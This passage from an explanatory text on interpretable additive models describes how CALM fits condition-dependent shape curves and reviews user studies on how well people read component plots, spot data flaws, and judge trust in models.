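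g(E[Y]) = β₀ + f₁[r₁](x₁) + … + fₚ[rₚ](xₚ)

Here rⱼ is the index of the curve used for feature j, which depends on the other features' values. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. Moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on a working day and raises it by 134 on a day off.

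The algorithm finds the conditions in four steps.

1. It trains an ordinary model, by default boosted trees, that can use any interaction.
2. For each feature, it traces how that model's output changes with the feature in each individual case. If the feature has no interactions, these traces have the same shape.
3. Where the traces differ most, it grows a small decision tree that splits the cases by conditions on other features, so that the traces within each group are more alike. With the default depth of two, a feature can have up to four curves. Because the trees for two interacting features often capture the same interaction, the algorithm keeps only trees that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the first model.
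4. It fits all the curves to the data by boosting, and updates each curve using only the cases that meet its conditions.

A change in one feature can also switch another feature to a different curve. Temperature and year each have one curve for hours up to 6 and another from 7 onwards. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore raises the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve shows. The hour plot marks this hidden jump with a dotted line and an arrow showing its direction.

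The contribution of +246 is not the only value consistent with the model's predictions. One could raise the whole working-day curve by 50, lower the day-off curve enough to keep their joint average at zero, and offset both changes in the component for the working-day feature. Every prediction would stay the same. CALM's centring rule allows this because it only requires a feature's curves to average zero together. The fall of 353 between 8 am and 10 am is the same either way, so changes along a curve are safer to interpret than its height.

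CALM's typical error on bicycle rentals was 62, compared with 100 for an EBM with single-feature curves and 55 for an EBM with pair terms. Across 24 datasets, it was never clearly worse than the single-feature EBM. It was clearly less accurate than the EBM with pair terms on 11 datasets and more accurate on one.

### Curves against heatmaps

The user study in the CALM paper had 25 participants, from novices to experts in machine learning. They answered multiple-choice questions about how the hour affects bicycle rentals, first using CALM's curves and then a main curve with heatmaps. They got 54% of the answers right with CALM and 34% with heatmaps.

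Participants answered two questions. One asked how long it takes for the passing hours to lower the prediction by 50 rentals, and 40% answered correctly with CALM, compared with 12% with heatmaps. On the other, 68% answered correctly with CALM and 56% with heatmaps. In total, participants gave 27 correct answers out of 50 with CALM and 17 with heatmaps.

Nearly all of CALM's advantage came from the 13 people who rated themselves advanced or expert. They got 17 of 26 answers right with CALM (65.4%) and 8 of 26 with heatmaps (30.8%). That leaves the other participants with 10 of 24 right with CALM and 9 of 24 with heatmaps, so the study gives almost no evidence that CALM helps less experienced readers.

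The order of the tasks is another weakness. Everyone used CALM first, after instructions and five warm-up questions on a simpler CALM model. The heatmaps had no equivalent warm-up. Participants may have been tired when they reached the heatmaps, or they may have benefited from already knowing the data. The paper acknowledges that it did not balance the order. Participants also found CALM easier to use and felt more confident with it, but the warm-up practice could explain that.

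The study did not include an ordinary additive model, so it doesn't measure how much harder a plot is to read when it has several curves. Neither this study nor the one by Tan and colleagues had participants make a complete prediction, which would require adding values from several plots.

### Effort and the number of turns in a curve

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, measured how much mental effort people report when reading component plots. They recruited 83 people online and kept the 57 who answered all five questions of a graph-reading test correctly. These participants rated their effort on a nine-point scale for a selection of 144 plots, which came from three kinds of additive model and had no feature names or other context.

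The number of local peaks and troughs in a curve explained 86.4% of the variance in the plots' average ratings. The percentage would be lower for one person reading the plots of one model, because the researchers averaged at least 12 ratings per plot, which removes most of the disagreement between readers, and chose plots that covered a wide range of complexity.

The ratings measure perceived effort, and a curve that is easy to read can still mislead. The dip in the EBM's curve for the P/F ratio was a sign that missing values had been filled in. Splines hid this dip, which adds a trough and a peak to the curve. An analyst who chose the model with the fewest turns would therefore prefer a curve that doesn't show the problem with the data.

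### Spotting a flaw

The bicycle data contained an error that made demand look low in spring and high in winter. Four of the 12 people shown five curves noticed it, compared with one of the 12 shown the larger tree. With groups this small, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Kaur and colleagues planted flaws for 11 data scientists at a large technology company to find while examining a model of incomes in the US census data. Six used an EBM with its component plots, and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model with nearly the same accuracy. The researchers asked questions designed to draw attention to six problems, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

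| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for a tenth of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One job category listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Model trained on 1994 data but proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

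The last two problems hardly require reading a curve. Participants noticed the first four in 11 of 44 opportunities. One person using the EBM saw the spike at age 38, could not explain it, and decided it made sense. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

The duplicated education feature is a case of concurvity, and few people noticed it even though the questions covered each version. The table combines users of both tools, so it doesn't show whether component plots helped more than SHAP.

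### Trusting the model

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. People who saw the EBM's plots answered more of the four factual questions correctly than those who saw SHAP plots, were more confident that they understood the plots, and reported less mental effort. The survey compared two software packages applied to two different models, so it does not isolate the effect of component plots.

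Participants could read a value off a plot without knowing what the value meant. Only 1.9% could accurately explain the score axis of a component plot or the equivalent SHAP plot. Another 7.5% gave a partly accurate explanation, 43% repeated the axis label, and the rest misunderstood the axis.

For about half the participants, the researchers swapped the feature names in the importance rankings and in the explanations of individual predictions, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This lowered participants' confidence that the model was reasonable but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds rated it as ready. The researchers did not alter the component plots, so the survey does not show whether a wrong curve would reduce trust.

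The 2020 survey had no group without an explanation tool. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included such a control group in an experiment with 119 practitioners. Those who had static plots from an additive model or SHAP spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The result combines the additive model with SHAP, but it weakens the earlier survey's case for component plots, because a tool can be better than SHAP and still worse than ordinary data analysis.

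The 2024 experiment also complicates two findings from 2020. In 2020, people who were more confident in their understanding or had more experience tended to be more accurate. In 2024, people who were less confident and more sceptical tended to be more accurate, and experience did not stop people from settling for a merely plausible answer.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP on Titanic passenger data. On ten questions, novices averaged 80.9% correct and experts 74.2%, a difference smaller than its standard error. Novices studied all the plots, while experts checked a few against their own hypotheses. The researchers saw a risk that novices would rely on the plots too much. No participant used an additive model, so these results do not test the 2020 findings about component plots.

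Studies of component plots have so far measured trust through questionnaires and ratings of readiness for deployment. None of them measured whether the plots make people follow a wrong prediction. They also did not score readers' conclusions about curves from a simulated process against the known truth, which would directly test whether people mistake a suppressor's curve for an association.
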